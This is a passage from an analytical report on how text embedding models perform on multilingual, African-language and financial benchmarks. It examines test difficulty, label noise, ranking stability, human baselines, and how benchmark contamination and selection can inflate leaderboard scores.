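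Google wrote this paper about its own model, and the top two models are both Google's. They are also not independent, because Google trained EmbeddingGemma to reproduce Gemini Embedding's vectors. A developer can choose which extra benchmarks to report, and is more likely to report those on which its model does well. The other models' low scores are still informative, since most are far below what a usable search engine needs. The size of EmbeddingGemma's lead is less certain, and other researchers found the lead reversed in a test on African languages.

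The same paper includes an easier cross-lingual test, XOR-Retrieve, with queries in seven languages. It measures how often the answer appears in the first 5,000 tokens of retrieved text. The answer appeared there for 69% of queries with text-embedding-3-large and 84% with EmbeddingGemma. The two tests use different measures, so their scores can't be compared directly, but OpenAI's model can clearly do cross-lingual search in some languages.

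### Searching a mixed pool

Azime and colleagues also merged the health articles in all eleven languages into one collection, so each claim had eleven correct articles, one in each language. They scored the results twice, once counting only the article in the query's language as correct and once counting all eleven.

One of the models in this test was AfriE5, a version of multilingual-e5-large-instruct that Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025), in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, trained further on African languages. These are the average scores for queries in the ten African languages:

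| Model | Collection in the query's language | Mixed pool, same-language article counts | Mixed pool, all eleven versions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 42.4 | 42.3 | 11.4 |
| AfriE5 | 41.7 | 31.9 | 22.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 36.6 | 22.1 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 31.8 | 29.9 | 11.7 |

Azime and colleagues put the fall in the last column at roughly 50 to 70% compared with counting only the same-language article. Some of this fall comes from how the score is calculated. With eleven correct articles, the best possible ordering fills all ten places with correct results, for a total credit of 4.54 instead of the 1 available when only the same-language article counts. A model that ranks the article in the query's language first but finds none of the others gets 1/4.54, or 22 points, even though its search within that language is perfect.

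The same calculation gives an estimate of how much the models found in other languages. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, articles in the query's own language can account for at most 42.3/4.54 = 9.3 of its 11.4 points. The other ten languages contributed little more than two points, so for an African-language query this model retrieves very few of the relevant articles in other languages. For AfriE5, the query's own language accounts for at most 7 of its 22.3 points, and most of the rest came from articles in other languages.

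A Hausa speaker who reads only Hausa would do better with multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which lost almost nothing when the other languages were added, while a fact-checker who can translate the results would do better with AfriE5. English queries helped only somewhat. When all eleven versions counted, multilingual-e5-large-instruct scored 23.4 on English queries and AfriE5 scored 29.9.

*MIMO* (2026), a paper on training models for mixed pools, reports a quite different order of models. Averaged over six tests, Qwen3 Embedding 8B scored 72.6 on nDCG@20 (like nDCG@10, but covering the first twenty results), bge-m3 scored 59.7 and multilingual-e5-large-instruct only 42.4. In the African pool, Qwen3 Embedding 8B and multilingual-e5-large-instruct had been level when all versions counted. A result from one mix of languages is therefore a poor guide to another. Some models also favour documents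 in particular languages, whatever their content.

### Which models lead across many languages?

When Enevoldsen and colleagues released MMTEB in early 2025, the results seemed to show that size mattered less outside English. The leading models on English text were built on language models with 7 billion parameters. Across many languages, the best publicly available model was multilingual-e5-large-instruct, with 560 million. The table shows the average scores of the top three models, and of one trained for English, on three of the benchmarks:

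| Model | Parameters | Multilingual | European languages | Languages of India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.56 billion | 63.2 | 62.2 | 70.2 |
| GritLM-7B | 7 billion | 60.9 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 7 billion | 60.3 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| all-mpnet-base (English) | 0.1 billion | 42.5 | 44.7 | 33.6 |

The small model's advantage came mostly from less widely spoken languages. GritLM-7B was slightly ahead of it on the European benchmark but ten points behind on the Indian one. Enevoldsen and colleagues found this advantage clearest for languages with fewer than 300 million speakers. They attribute it to pretraining, because both 7-billion-parameter models start from Mistral, which was trained mainly on English text. GritLM-7B still did better on the multilingual benchmark's retrieval tasks, scoring 58.3 to multilingual-e5-large-instruct's 57.1.

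With almost no multilingual training, the English model scored 12.9 on the Indian benchmark's retrieval tasks, while multilingual-e5-large, the E5 version without instruction tuning, scored 82.6.

Large models have since taken the top places on the multilingual leaderboard. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B led in October 2025, according to the paper of the same name (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025). By 6 April 2026 the leader was Harrier, Microsoft's 27-billion-parameter model. Microsoft (2026) gives its average as 74.3, eleven points above multilingual-e5-large-instruct. Of the top seven models listed in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, six have between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Google does not disclose the size of the other, Gemini Embedding.

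The ranking may slightly overstate the rise of large models, because the top two were each trained on about a quarter of the benchmark's datasets. Harrier, in first place, has a zero-shot score of 78%, and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, in second, has 73%. The next five models have zero-shot scores of 99%.

Small models have improved as well. Microsoft's smallest Harrier has 270 million parameters and averages 66.5, more than the 2025 leader, a model twice its size. Among small models, more parameters do not guarantee better results. The Granite model with 311 million parameters beats EmbeddingGemma 2, which has 744 million, by almost five points on multilingual retrieval.

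Adding languages can make a small model worse at English, though. The multilingual Granite model scores 52.6 on English retrieval, while *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* reports 56.4 for an English-only version with half as many parameters. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports better multilingual results than the first EmbeddingGemma and slightly worse English ones, although Google also made many other changes, including adding support for images and sound.

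These averages are a poor guide to how models perform in a particular language. *MTEB-BR* (2026) tested models on 22 Brazilian Portuguese tasks, all using text originally written in Portuguese rather than machine translations. For the 55 models that also appear on the multilingual leaderboard, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.75, and the model in third place globally came 49th in Portuguese. Brazilian Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers, so the problem affects widely spoken languages too.

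### African languages as a test of the leaderboard

AfriMTEB, the benchmark that Uemura and colleagues built, covers 59 African languages with 38 datasets. MMTEB had no African-language data at all for several kinds of task, such as detecting hate speech, and only one African language for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average over AfriMTEB's eight task types, followed by the scores for five of them:

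| Model | Average | Retrieval | Translation matching | Clustering | Classification | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriE5 | 62.4 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 61.3 | 74.1 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 60.6 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| bge-m3 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 40.0 | 58.7 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 51.8 | 57.3 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 41.9 | 61.3 |
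| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 50.5 | 69.9 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 43.7 | 52.0 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 54.1 |

The 2025 pattern also holds for African languages. Qwen3 Embedding 8B ranked fourth on the multilingual leaderboard in April 2026, far above multilingual-e5-large-instruct, but it scores eleven points lower than that model here. The other models with 7 billion parameters or more also average between 50 and 53. Size does help within a family, as the three Qwen3 models score 43.7, 48.2 and 50.5 from smallest to largest. However, the largest still trails bge-m3, which has fewer than 600 million parameters. Harrier, the current leader, is newer than this benchmark, so these results don't show whether it has closed the gap.

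Most of Qwen3's deficit comes from two of the eight task types. It trails multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 37 points in translation matching and 20 in clustering, but by only four in retrieval. For searching documents in one African language, the gap between them is therefore much smaller than the averages suggest. Gemini Embedding scores highest in retrieval, and without translation matching it would average 59.0, just above multilingual-e5-large-instruct and level with AfriE5. The team that built this benchmark also trained the model that leads it, as is the case with several of the specialised benchmarks.

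Uemura and colleagues also tested EmbeddingGemma, on a smaller version of the benchmark with the same nine languages for nearly every task. Its results contrast sharply with those in Google's paper:

| Test | EmbeddingGemma | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME-UP, 20 mostly South Asian languages | 47.7 | 18.7 | 6.6 |
| AfriMTEB retrieval, nine African languages | 10.6 | 75.7 | 46.3 |

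The scores aren't comparable because the tests use different tasks and measures, but the three models also rank in a completely different order. EmbeddingGemma may really be strong in South Asian languages and weak in African ones. The way the researchers ran the models may also have affected the ranking. EmbeddingGemma is designed to receive a short task description before each text, and Uemura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully tune the prompt formats, to which some models may be sensitive.

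Going by Google's own figures, the weakness seems at least partly real. Vera and colleagues report that EmbeddingGemma scores 64.4 on MTEB's translation matching, which covers many small languages, while multilingual-e5-large-instruct scores 80.1. Their conclusion that EmbeddingGemma has "exceptional capability in low-resource languages" is therefore too broad. It holds for the languages in XTREME-UP, except Boro.

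Many languages lack enough test data to check such claims. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026), a study of Slavic languages, cautions that in many low-resource settings the test data are too sparse or repetitive for stable conclusions.

### Text that is both specialised and non-English

A hospital in Nairobi or Addis Ababa may have text that is both medical and not in English. If the two losses add up, a model that loses 10 points on medical text and 20 points on Amharic should lose 30 on Amharic medical text. The combined loss could be smaller, for instance if both losses come from the same weakness in the model, or larger if unfamiliar terms are harder to interpret in a language the model handles poorly.

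*AfrIFact* allows a rough check because it has a second set of claims about news and Wikipedia articles on local culture. Azime and colleagues combined these articles with the health articles, in all languages, into a single collection. The scores below count only articles in the query's language. The last column shows what a model would score on African health claims if its losses added up exactly.

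| Model | English, culture and news | English, health | African languages, culture and news | African languages, health | African health if losses add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 73.5 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 59.7 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| AfriE5 | 75.2 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 42.6 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 29.8 | 50.2 |
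| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 41.4 | 50.6 | 37.0 | 24.2 | 46.2 |

For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the loss is 12 points for health, 20 for the African languages and 31 for both together, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. For AfriE5, the combined loss is smaller than the sum. The Qwen3 models did better on health than on culture and news in English, but worse in African languages, where their health scores were at least 20 points below what adding the two separate effects would predict.

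It would be easy to conclude that specialised content and an unfamiliar language make each other worse for Qwen3. A second task in the same paper casts doubt on this. Here the system already has the right article and only needs to find the sentences that support or refute the claim. The measure is nDCG@3, which covers the first three results, and Azime and colleagues included BM25:

| Method | English, culture and news | English, health | African languages, culture and news | African languages, health |
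|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 38.1 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 68.5 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 75.9 | 78.5 | 50.8 | 37.0 |

All three methods scored slightly higher on health than on culture and news in English, but much lower in African languages. The loss from changing both language and topic exceeds the sum of the two separate losses by 19 points for BM25 and by 16 for each of the two embedding models. BM25 needs no training, so a lack of African medical text in training can't explain its loss, and something about the data must make these health claims harder to match.

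The most likely cause is translation. Annotators wrote the African-language culture and news claims directly from articles in the same language, so claim and article tend to share words. They wrote the health claims only in English, from English articles. Translators then translated the claims and articles separately, and may have chosen different words for the same thing. This would hurt BM25 most, but it would also make the task harder for an embedding model.

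The extra loss in *AfrIFact* is therefore weak evidence that the two problems compound. The comparison between health and culture is also rough, because the culture and news articles differ between languages. The health articles are public information from the World Health Organization and are much less specialised than hospital case notes.

Some specialised text outside English causes little trouble. Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a large model only on English, and it ranked the top results in Chinese medical searches as well as a specialist model did. But Chinese text is plentiful, and the model had been trained on a lot of it before fine-tuning. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* covers specialised text in more languages, with 30 retrieval tasks in 22 languages drawn from law, finance, code and healthcare. Separating the quality lost to specialised content from the quality lost to language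 would also take matched general text in each language, and queries written in that language rather than translated into it.

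## Could the lower scores come from harder or noisier tests?

The embedding model bge-en-icl scores 72 on MTEB and 63 on the financial benchmark FinMTEB. It could handle financial text as well as other text and still score nine points lower, because the financial test may be harder or noisier. In a noisy test, the answer key is wrong or arbitrary in places, so even a perfect model would lose points.

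Sentences in FinMTEB average 26 tokens, against 18 in MTEB, so the financial texts look harder. To test whether this explains the lower scores, Tang and Yang measured the difficulty of each dataset in four ways, then compared financial and general datasets of similar difficulty.

### Four measures of difficulty

For the first measure, Tang and Yang turned the examples into questions, gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and recorded how often it answered wrongly. This error rate is the only one of the four measures that depends on the task as well as the text. It also reflects some noise, since a faulty answer key causes correct answers to be counted as errors. But GPT-4o mini may lack some of the same financial knowledge that the embedding models lack. Matching datasets on its error rate would then hide part of the weakness that Tang and Yang are trying to measure.

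The other three measures use only the text:

- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the words are, based on how often each one occurs. A text of four different words has an entropy of 2 bits and a text of eight different words has 3, so longer texts tend to score higher whatever they say.
- **Readability** is the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. It adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables and multiplies the sum by 0.4. "The put is deep in the money" gets 2.8, although many adults could not explain it.
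- **Dependency distance** is the average distance, in words, between words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. It averages 2.49 in MTEB and 2.85 in FinMTEB.

These three can't detect wrong labels, and they don't account for how many documents a model has to search or how fine the distinctions are. The same company reports could be used for an easy task, such as sorting them by industry, or a very hard one, such as spotting a slight change in a risk warning.

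### Comparing datasets of similar difficulty

Tang and Yang sorted the datasets into low, medium and high difficulty, using one measure at a time, and averaged the seven models' scores in each group. The models scored lower on financial datasets than on general ones in every group, whichever measure they used. When they measured difficulty by readability, for example, the financial scores averaged around 50 in the low group, 60 in the medium group and 30 in the high group.

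However, the groups mix different types of task. Financial scores fall furthest below general ones on sentence similarity, so a group with several financial similarity datasets would score poorly even if its texts were easy to read. Comparing scores within each type of task would have avoided this problem.

They also fitted a straight line to each benchmark, predicting the score from the difficulty. The intercept is the predicted score at a difficulty of zero, and the slope is the change in score for each unit of difficulty:

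| Measure | MTEB intercept | FinMTEB intercept | MTEB slope | FinMTEB slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini's error rate | 0.66 | 0.61 | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.70 | −0.028 | −0.020 |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Dependency distance | 1.23 | 0.94 | −0.27 | −0.18 |

The MTEB intercept is higher for all four measures, which Tang and Yang take as evidence of a gap at equal difficulty. They say they rescaled both scores and difficulty to run from 0 to 1, but this can't be true of dependency distance, because the MTEB line would then run from 1.23 down to 0.96, putting the average score between 96 and 123 out of 100. With the original distances, the line gives a plausible score of 0.56 (1.2341 − 0.2703 × 2.49), so Tang and Yang almost certainly left this measure on its original scale.

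The mistake matters because the intercepts are then predicted scores for text with a dependency distance of zero, which doesn't exist, so the 30-point gap between them is meaningless. At MTEB's average distance of 2.49, the lines are 7.6 points apart, and at FinMTEB's average of 2.85 they are 4.4 points apart. They cross at about 3.3, and above that the financial texts have the higher predicted score.

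On the same lines, the average MTEB text is at 56 and the average financial text is at 42, a gap of 14 points before any adjustment. By this rough calculation, the difference in dependency distance accounts for about half to two thirds of the gap. Tang and Yang's figures therefore suggest that difficulty drives much of the drop, although they conclude that it is not the cause.

GPT-4o mini's error rate supports them better. On the datasets where the model made the fewest errors, the financial line is 5 points below the MTEB line, and halfway up the error scale it is 17 points below. Entropy is little help, because MTEB scores rise slightly as it increases, so it doesn't seem to measure difficulty on MTEB.

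### What 500 resamples can and cannot show

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Tang and Yang pooled the examples for each task, drew 50 at random and scored a model on them. They did this 500 times for each of the seven models on each benchmark, which gave 7,000 scores per task. They then ran an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores between possible causes, and found that the benchmark had a highly significant effect on scores in every task.

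The 500 resamples all come from the same datasets, though, so they aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. Using 5,000 resamples would have made the result look even more certain without adding any financial text. The test can show that the gap on these datasets is larger than chance in the choice of examples would produce, but not that models do worse on financial text in general. Evidence for that depends on how many datasets there are and how well they represent the field. For sentence similarity, FinMTEB has four datasets, two of them in English.

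This analysis also implies a gap more than three times as large as the average loss in the paper's own score table. If seven models score on average $d$ lower on one benchmark than on the other, the sum of squares for the benchmark is 14 × (d/2)², or 3.5d². Tang and Yang report a sum of squares of 0.08 for the average over all tasks, so $d$ is about 0.15, or 15 points. The average loss in the score table is 4.4 points, and they don't explain the difference.

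In the same analysis, the choice of model accounted for about 17 times as much of the variation in retrieval scores as the choice of benchmark. This suggests that the benchmark is not the main cause of the lower retrieval scores.

### Are the general and financial rankings really unrelated?

Tang and Yang also report that a model's rank on MTEB has no significant correlation with its rank on FinMTEB. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones:

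$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlations for individual tasks range from −0.80 for classification to 0.60 for summarisation, and none has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

The paper describes seven models, but these figures fit five. With five models and no ties, the formula can only give multiples of 0.1, and every correlation in the table is a multiple of 0.1. With seven models, the possible values are 1/28 apart and don't include 0.30 or −0.80. The p-values fit five models too. A correlation of 0.30 has a p-value of 0.62 with five models, as in the paper, but 0.51 with seven. With seven models, −0.80 would have a p-value of about 0.03, making it significant evidence that the better general classifiers are worse at finance.

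Five models are too few for this test. The paper's p-values match the standard approximation, under which only a correlation of 0.9 or more counts as significant. An exact count is stricter. Of the 120 possible orders, 10 (8%) have a correlation at least as extreme as 0.9 or −0.9, so even 0.9 would miss the usual 5% threshold. Two rankings could agree quite well and still fail the test, so a non-significant result here doesn't mean that they are unrelated.

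The overall scores of all seven models are more informative. Between MTEB and FinMTEB, the models move by 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0 and 0 places. The squares of these numbers add up to 14, so

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 14}{7\times 48}=0.75$$

This agreement is fairly strong but just misses significance (p = 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the method). The correlation is still 0.71 with the revised scores from Tang and Yang's later paper. That paper reports the same task correlations and analysis of variance as the first, even though the scores changed.

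The 0.75 correlation between MTEB and the financial benchmark overstates how useful MTEB is for choosing a financial model, because two weak models come last on both and raise the figure. Among the top five models, the correlation is only 0.30. MTEB can help a bank rule out poor models, but on this evidence it is little help in choosing the best of the good ones for finance.

Reordering among good models also happens without a change of field. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared model rankings on two sets of English classification tests, one of 22 datasets and one of eight from MTEB. Only two of the 22 come from finance or banking, and the two sets share some datasets. Across 38 models of several kinds, the rankings agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.69. Among the eleven embedding models, the correlation was only 0.31.

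Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.31 means that the tests put about 36 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The overall MTEB and FinMTEB rankings put 17 of 21 pairs in the same order, a correlation of 0.62. The comparison is a little unfair, because ten of Aarab's eleven embedding models scored between 55 and 62 on the larger set, so small differences could easily change their order. Even so, some difference between the MTEB and FinMTEB rankings does not prove that finance needs something special.

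Average scores also differ between general tests. The embedding models averaged 57 on the larger set and 63 on the MTEB tasks, a bigger gap than their average drop on finance. Aarab attributes this mostly to the mix of tasks. The larger set includes emotion classification, which the MTEB tasks do not, and the models averaged only 39 on it.

### How well do people do on the same tests?

We can find out whether a test has sensible answers by having people take it, but not from statistics about the text. If people do well where models do badly, the models are probably missing something. The test itself may be at fault if people also do badly and disagree with each other.

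*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 13 embedding models on the same items from 16 MTEB tasks, some in several languages. People averaged 77.6. Three models did better, and the best scored 80.1. People never beat the best model on English tasks, but they did on four of the ten combinations of task and language outside English.

The clearest difference was in judging whether a text is positive or negative. The English scores below are worked back from averages in the paper:

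| Language | People | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77.5 | 95.4 |
| Norwegian | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| Russian | 92.5 | 81.2 |
| Arabic | 95.0 | 77.5 |

The best model scored 18 points lower in Arabic than in English, while people scored 17.5 points higher. A harder or noisier Arabic test can't easily explain both results. People also outscored the best model on Arabic sentence similarity, by 67.5 to 40.9.

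The Russian similarity test is different, because a low score on it is weak evidence that a model handles Russian badly. People scored only 58.7 on it, and the best model scored 69.5. El Assadi and colleagues found pairs labelled as identical in meaning even though one text contained extra information, and texts with page numbers and advertisements left in.

English tests have faults as well. In one dataset, annotators must assign a single emotion to each text, and "i am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous" is labelled as fear. People scored 45.8 on this test, and the best model scored 75.4. In another test, where the task is to group scientific papers by subject, two people agreed no more often than by chance, and people scored 49.2 against 84.6 for the best model. El Assadi and colleagues think that models do well on such tests by reproducing the habits of whoever or whatever assigned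 the labels. General English scores may therefore overstate how well models understand the text, which would make the drop on another benchmark look larger than it is.

These human scores are rough. Each task had only 20 to 50 items, and one person did each task outside English. On a topic-grouping dataset that exists in several translations, people scored 76 in Arabic but only 54 in English, a figure again worked back from the averages. The difference probably comes more from who took the test than from the language. All the annotators were co-authors of the paper who work with language technology and aren't specialists in the subjects of the texts.

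El Assadi and colleagues also tested language models on 19 of the 26 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between human and language-model scores was 0.52, so the tests that were hard for people only partly matched those that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was not among the models tested, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using its error rate to measure difficulty.

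### Missing labels, translations and reused questions

In retrieval tests, annotators can't read a large collection in full for every query, so they leave some relevant documents unlabelled, and a model gets no credit for finding them. If a model ranks an unlabelled but relevant document first and the only labelled one second, its nDCG@10 is 63 instead of 100. Better models may lose more points this way because they find more of the unlabelled documents.

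The problem may be worse in specialised collections. Annual reports repeat standard wording across companies and years, so several passages may answer a question when only one has a label. Shrinking a collection does not solve the problem. To reduce the computation needed to run MMTEB, Enevoldsen and colleagues kept the top 250 documents that three search models found for each query, which are the ones most likely to be relevant but unlabelled.

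Translated tests can make scores too low or too high. Translation can make matches harder to find, as probably happened with the African health claims. But it can also keep the topics and phrasing of the English original, which helps models that learned from English or translated text. Enevoldsen and colleagues kept human translations in their main multilingual benchmark, but they acknowledge that some tasks copy the labels from English to the translations, and that this may favour such models. Scores for languages with few original tests could therefore be too high.

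Many of FinMTEB's datasets were made for other purposes. Its retrieval tasks, for example, include question-answering datasets in which the reader already has the right document. "What was revenue in 2019?" is clear beside one company's report, but in a collection of hundreds of reports it could refer to any of them. Questions like this would lower the scores. But e5-mistral-7b-instruct scored about ten points higher on FinMTEB's retrieval tasks than on MTEB's, so it had no drop in retrieval scores that such questions could explain.

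Pair classification changed more. In MTEB, a model has to spot duplicates and paraphrases, while in FinMTEB's English version it has to tell whether two news headlines belong to the same category, even if they are about different events. A bag-of-words baseline scored 71.4 on the FinMTEB task, while voyage-3-large, the best general model on FinMTEB overall, scored 65.2. The lower scores on this task could come more from the different definition of a match than from difficulty with financial language.

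On reranking, nearly all the modern models score between 97 and 99, so their order depends on tiny differences. The correlation of −0.10 between the general and financial rankings therefore means very little.

### How stable are multilingual rankings?

A model's fall from third place to tenth may mean nothing if the ranking depends on which datasets happen to be in the benchmark. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) examined this dependence using multilingual MTEB leaderboard results, only for models that had not been trained on the datasets.

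They grouped datasets that ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation above 0.9. Three times, they picked one dataset at random from each group and ranked the models again. They also tried 15 ways of combining the scores, and looked closely at English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

In translation matching, some top models kept stable ranks through all these changes in all five languages. In retrieval, this was true in four. Six of the nine task types passed the full test in at most one language, mostly because there were too few datasets to tell whether the rankings were stable. German, Spanish and Hindi have just one clustering dataset each, and 798 of the 1,037 languages in the data have only one dataset in total.

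Even a pass is a modest result, because the test swaps datasets that already rank the models in nearly the same way. It mostly shows the effect of no longer counting similar datasets several times. It can't show how a new kind of dataset would affect the rankings, and the French and Spanish retrieval rankings use only three datasets each.

The method of averaging also affected the rankings. The rank correlation between the new rankings and the leaderboard was 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, but 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval. Only Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B still did well across tasks in all five languages. A gap of a few places on the multilingual leaderboard is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another for search, especially outside English.

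### Losses that a harder test cannot explain

A harder test can lower every model's score, but that alone doesn't explain why some models lose much more than others on the same texts. On the African health articles, Qwen3 Embedding 8B lost 26 points and multilingual-e5-large lost 16. In cross-lingual search on XTREME-UP, scores ranged from 7 to 64 across models. Label noise and awkward translations may have lowered all of these scores, but the best results show that the tests were not impossible.

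Part of the average loss in African languages seems to come from the tests. BM25, which needs no training in any language, scored 21 points lower in African languages than in English when the task was to find evidence for claims about culture and news. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct scored 17 points lower. BM25 may do worse in languages whose words change form a lot, so its loss isn't a pure measure of difficulty. The Arabic sentiment loss is easier to attribute to the models, since people did better in Arabic than in English.

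The evidence for an average loss on finance is weaker. The loss disappears for some models when tasks count equally in both benchmarks, and differences in the texts may account for much of what remains. The 47-point fall in financial sentence similarity is too large to dismiss, but without human scores on those datasets, we cannot tell how much of it comes from the labels. Fin-E5 scores 2.9 points higher than the general model it started from, which is stronger evidence that general training had left at least a small gap.

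A harder financial test is unlikely to explain why bge-en-icl's score fell so much more than that of e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which is built on the same language model. But training on MTEB's own datasets may have inflated bge-en-icl's general score, which would make its drop larger.

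## Have the models been overfitted to public benchmarks?

A model is overfitted to a benchmark when its gains there do not carry over to new data of the same kind. If overfitting has inflated the models' general scores, the drop in their scores on finance or Swahili text looks larger than it is. Overfitting would also mislead anyone choosing a model from the leaderboard, because the most overfitted models would tend to be near the top.

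### How a score can end up too high

Test items sometimes end up in the training data, which is called contamination. This can easily happen by accident, because developers collect training pairs from the web, where public benchmarks are also published. Developers can search for exact copies of test items and delete them, but reworded copies are harder to find.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data are public, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the ones they found. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. Training on texts that were merely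 similar to the puzzles barely changed its accuracy. The reworded copies brought no gain on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there.

Solving puzzles is a different task from ranking documents, so an embedding model might gain much more or much less than 20 points. But the experiment shows that training on part of a benchmark can raise a model's score on the whole benchmark without making the model better at related tasks.

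Training on a benchmark's own training set, as most developers do, could have a similar effect. The training questions differ from the test questions, but they usually come from the same source and follow the same labelling rules, so the skill the model learns is real but may be narrow. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned E5, its scores on the two datasets whose training sets it had used rose by 16 points more than its scores on the other thirteen. The extra rise added 2.1 points to the average, more than a third of the total gain. Anyone who uses the average to predict performance on unfamiliar text will overestimate it by about 2 points.

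Developers can also tailor a model to a benchmark less directly, by concentrating its training on the fields they expect the benchmark to test. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, call this "biased overtraining" and distinguish it from contamination. Models trained this way do well in the fields the benchmark covers and worse in others.

A score can be too high even if the developer never trains on any benchmark data. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, tests them all on the benchmark and releases the one with the best score. Suppose also that all 100 are equally good, and that chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of $n$ scores exceeds the true quality by

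$$\sigma \times m_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $m_n$ is the average size of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, $m_n$ is about 2.51, so the winning version looks 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25 points better than it is. With 10 versions the figure is 0.77 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.62. (This assumes that the errors are independent. Versions that share most of their training would make similar errors, and the inflation would be smaller.)

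On a new test, the winning version would score about the same as the other 99. This kind of luck can change the order of models that are a point apart, but its effect is too small to produce a nine-point drop.

Selection can have a larger effect when the versions differ substantially. For example, adding classification data to the training mix might raise a model's MTEB average, which includes 12 classification datasets, without improving a law firm's search engine. The developer stephantul, in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, points out that anyone can raise their score on a fully public benchmark this way without training on its data. A developer can try many changes in private and disclose only the ones that worked.

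### What the zero-shot score tells a reader

MTEB's zero-shot score deals with one of these problems, training on the benchmark's own datasets. Chung and colleagues define it as

$$z = 1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of benchmark datasets that the model trained on and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark. On the second version of the English benchmark, which has 41 datasets, e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a zero-shot score of 95%. This corresponds to training on two of them, since 1 − 2/41 = 0.95.

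The score can be used to roughly correct a model's average. If training on a dataset adds $g$ extra points to the result on each dataset used, the average is too high by $(1-z)\times g$ points. If $g$ is 16, as it was for E5, the excess is 0.8 points for e5-mistral-7b-instruct. For Harrier, whose zero-shot score on the multilingual benchmark is 78%, it would be 3.5 points, so most of its eleven-point lead over multilingual-e5-large-instruct would remain. However, the 16 points come from search tasks in one experiment, and other tasks could gain more or less.

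Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models on the older English leaderboard scored well because they had been trained on benchmark tasks. They warn that models with lower scores might do better on unfamiliar data. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) adds that people often recommend a model with a slightly lower benchmark score if its zero-shot score is higher.

The zero-shot score has a weakness in that it relies on developers to disclose what they trained on. At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models with unknown training data. This hid a model if its developer admitted to training on a single benchmark dataset, but not if the developer disclosed nothing. Users objected that this punished honesty, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more gradual system.

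Even with full disclosure, a score of 100% would not rule out overfitting. The calculation typically covers only training sets, so it misses test items that leaked without the developer's knowledge. It also misses artificial training data written to resemble a benchmark, and cases where developers tested many versions of a model and kept the best. Finally, it counts a dataset as used whether the model saw a few hundred examples or all of them many times.

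The zero-shot score also depends on the version of the benchmark. A model trained only on the four datasets most developers use (MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER) would have a zero-shot score of 93% on the old English benchmark of 56 datasets. On the new one, which leaves out MS MARCO and Natural Questions, the same model would have at least 95%. IBM did not train its Granite models on MS MARCO because of the dataset's licence, so *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) also reports an average without MS MARCO, to compare them more fairly with competitors that were trained on it.

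### Two models built on Mistral 7B

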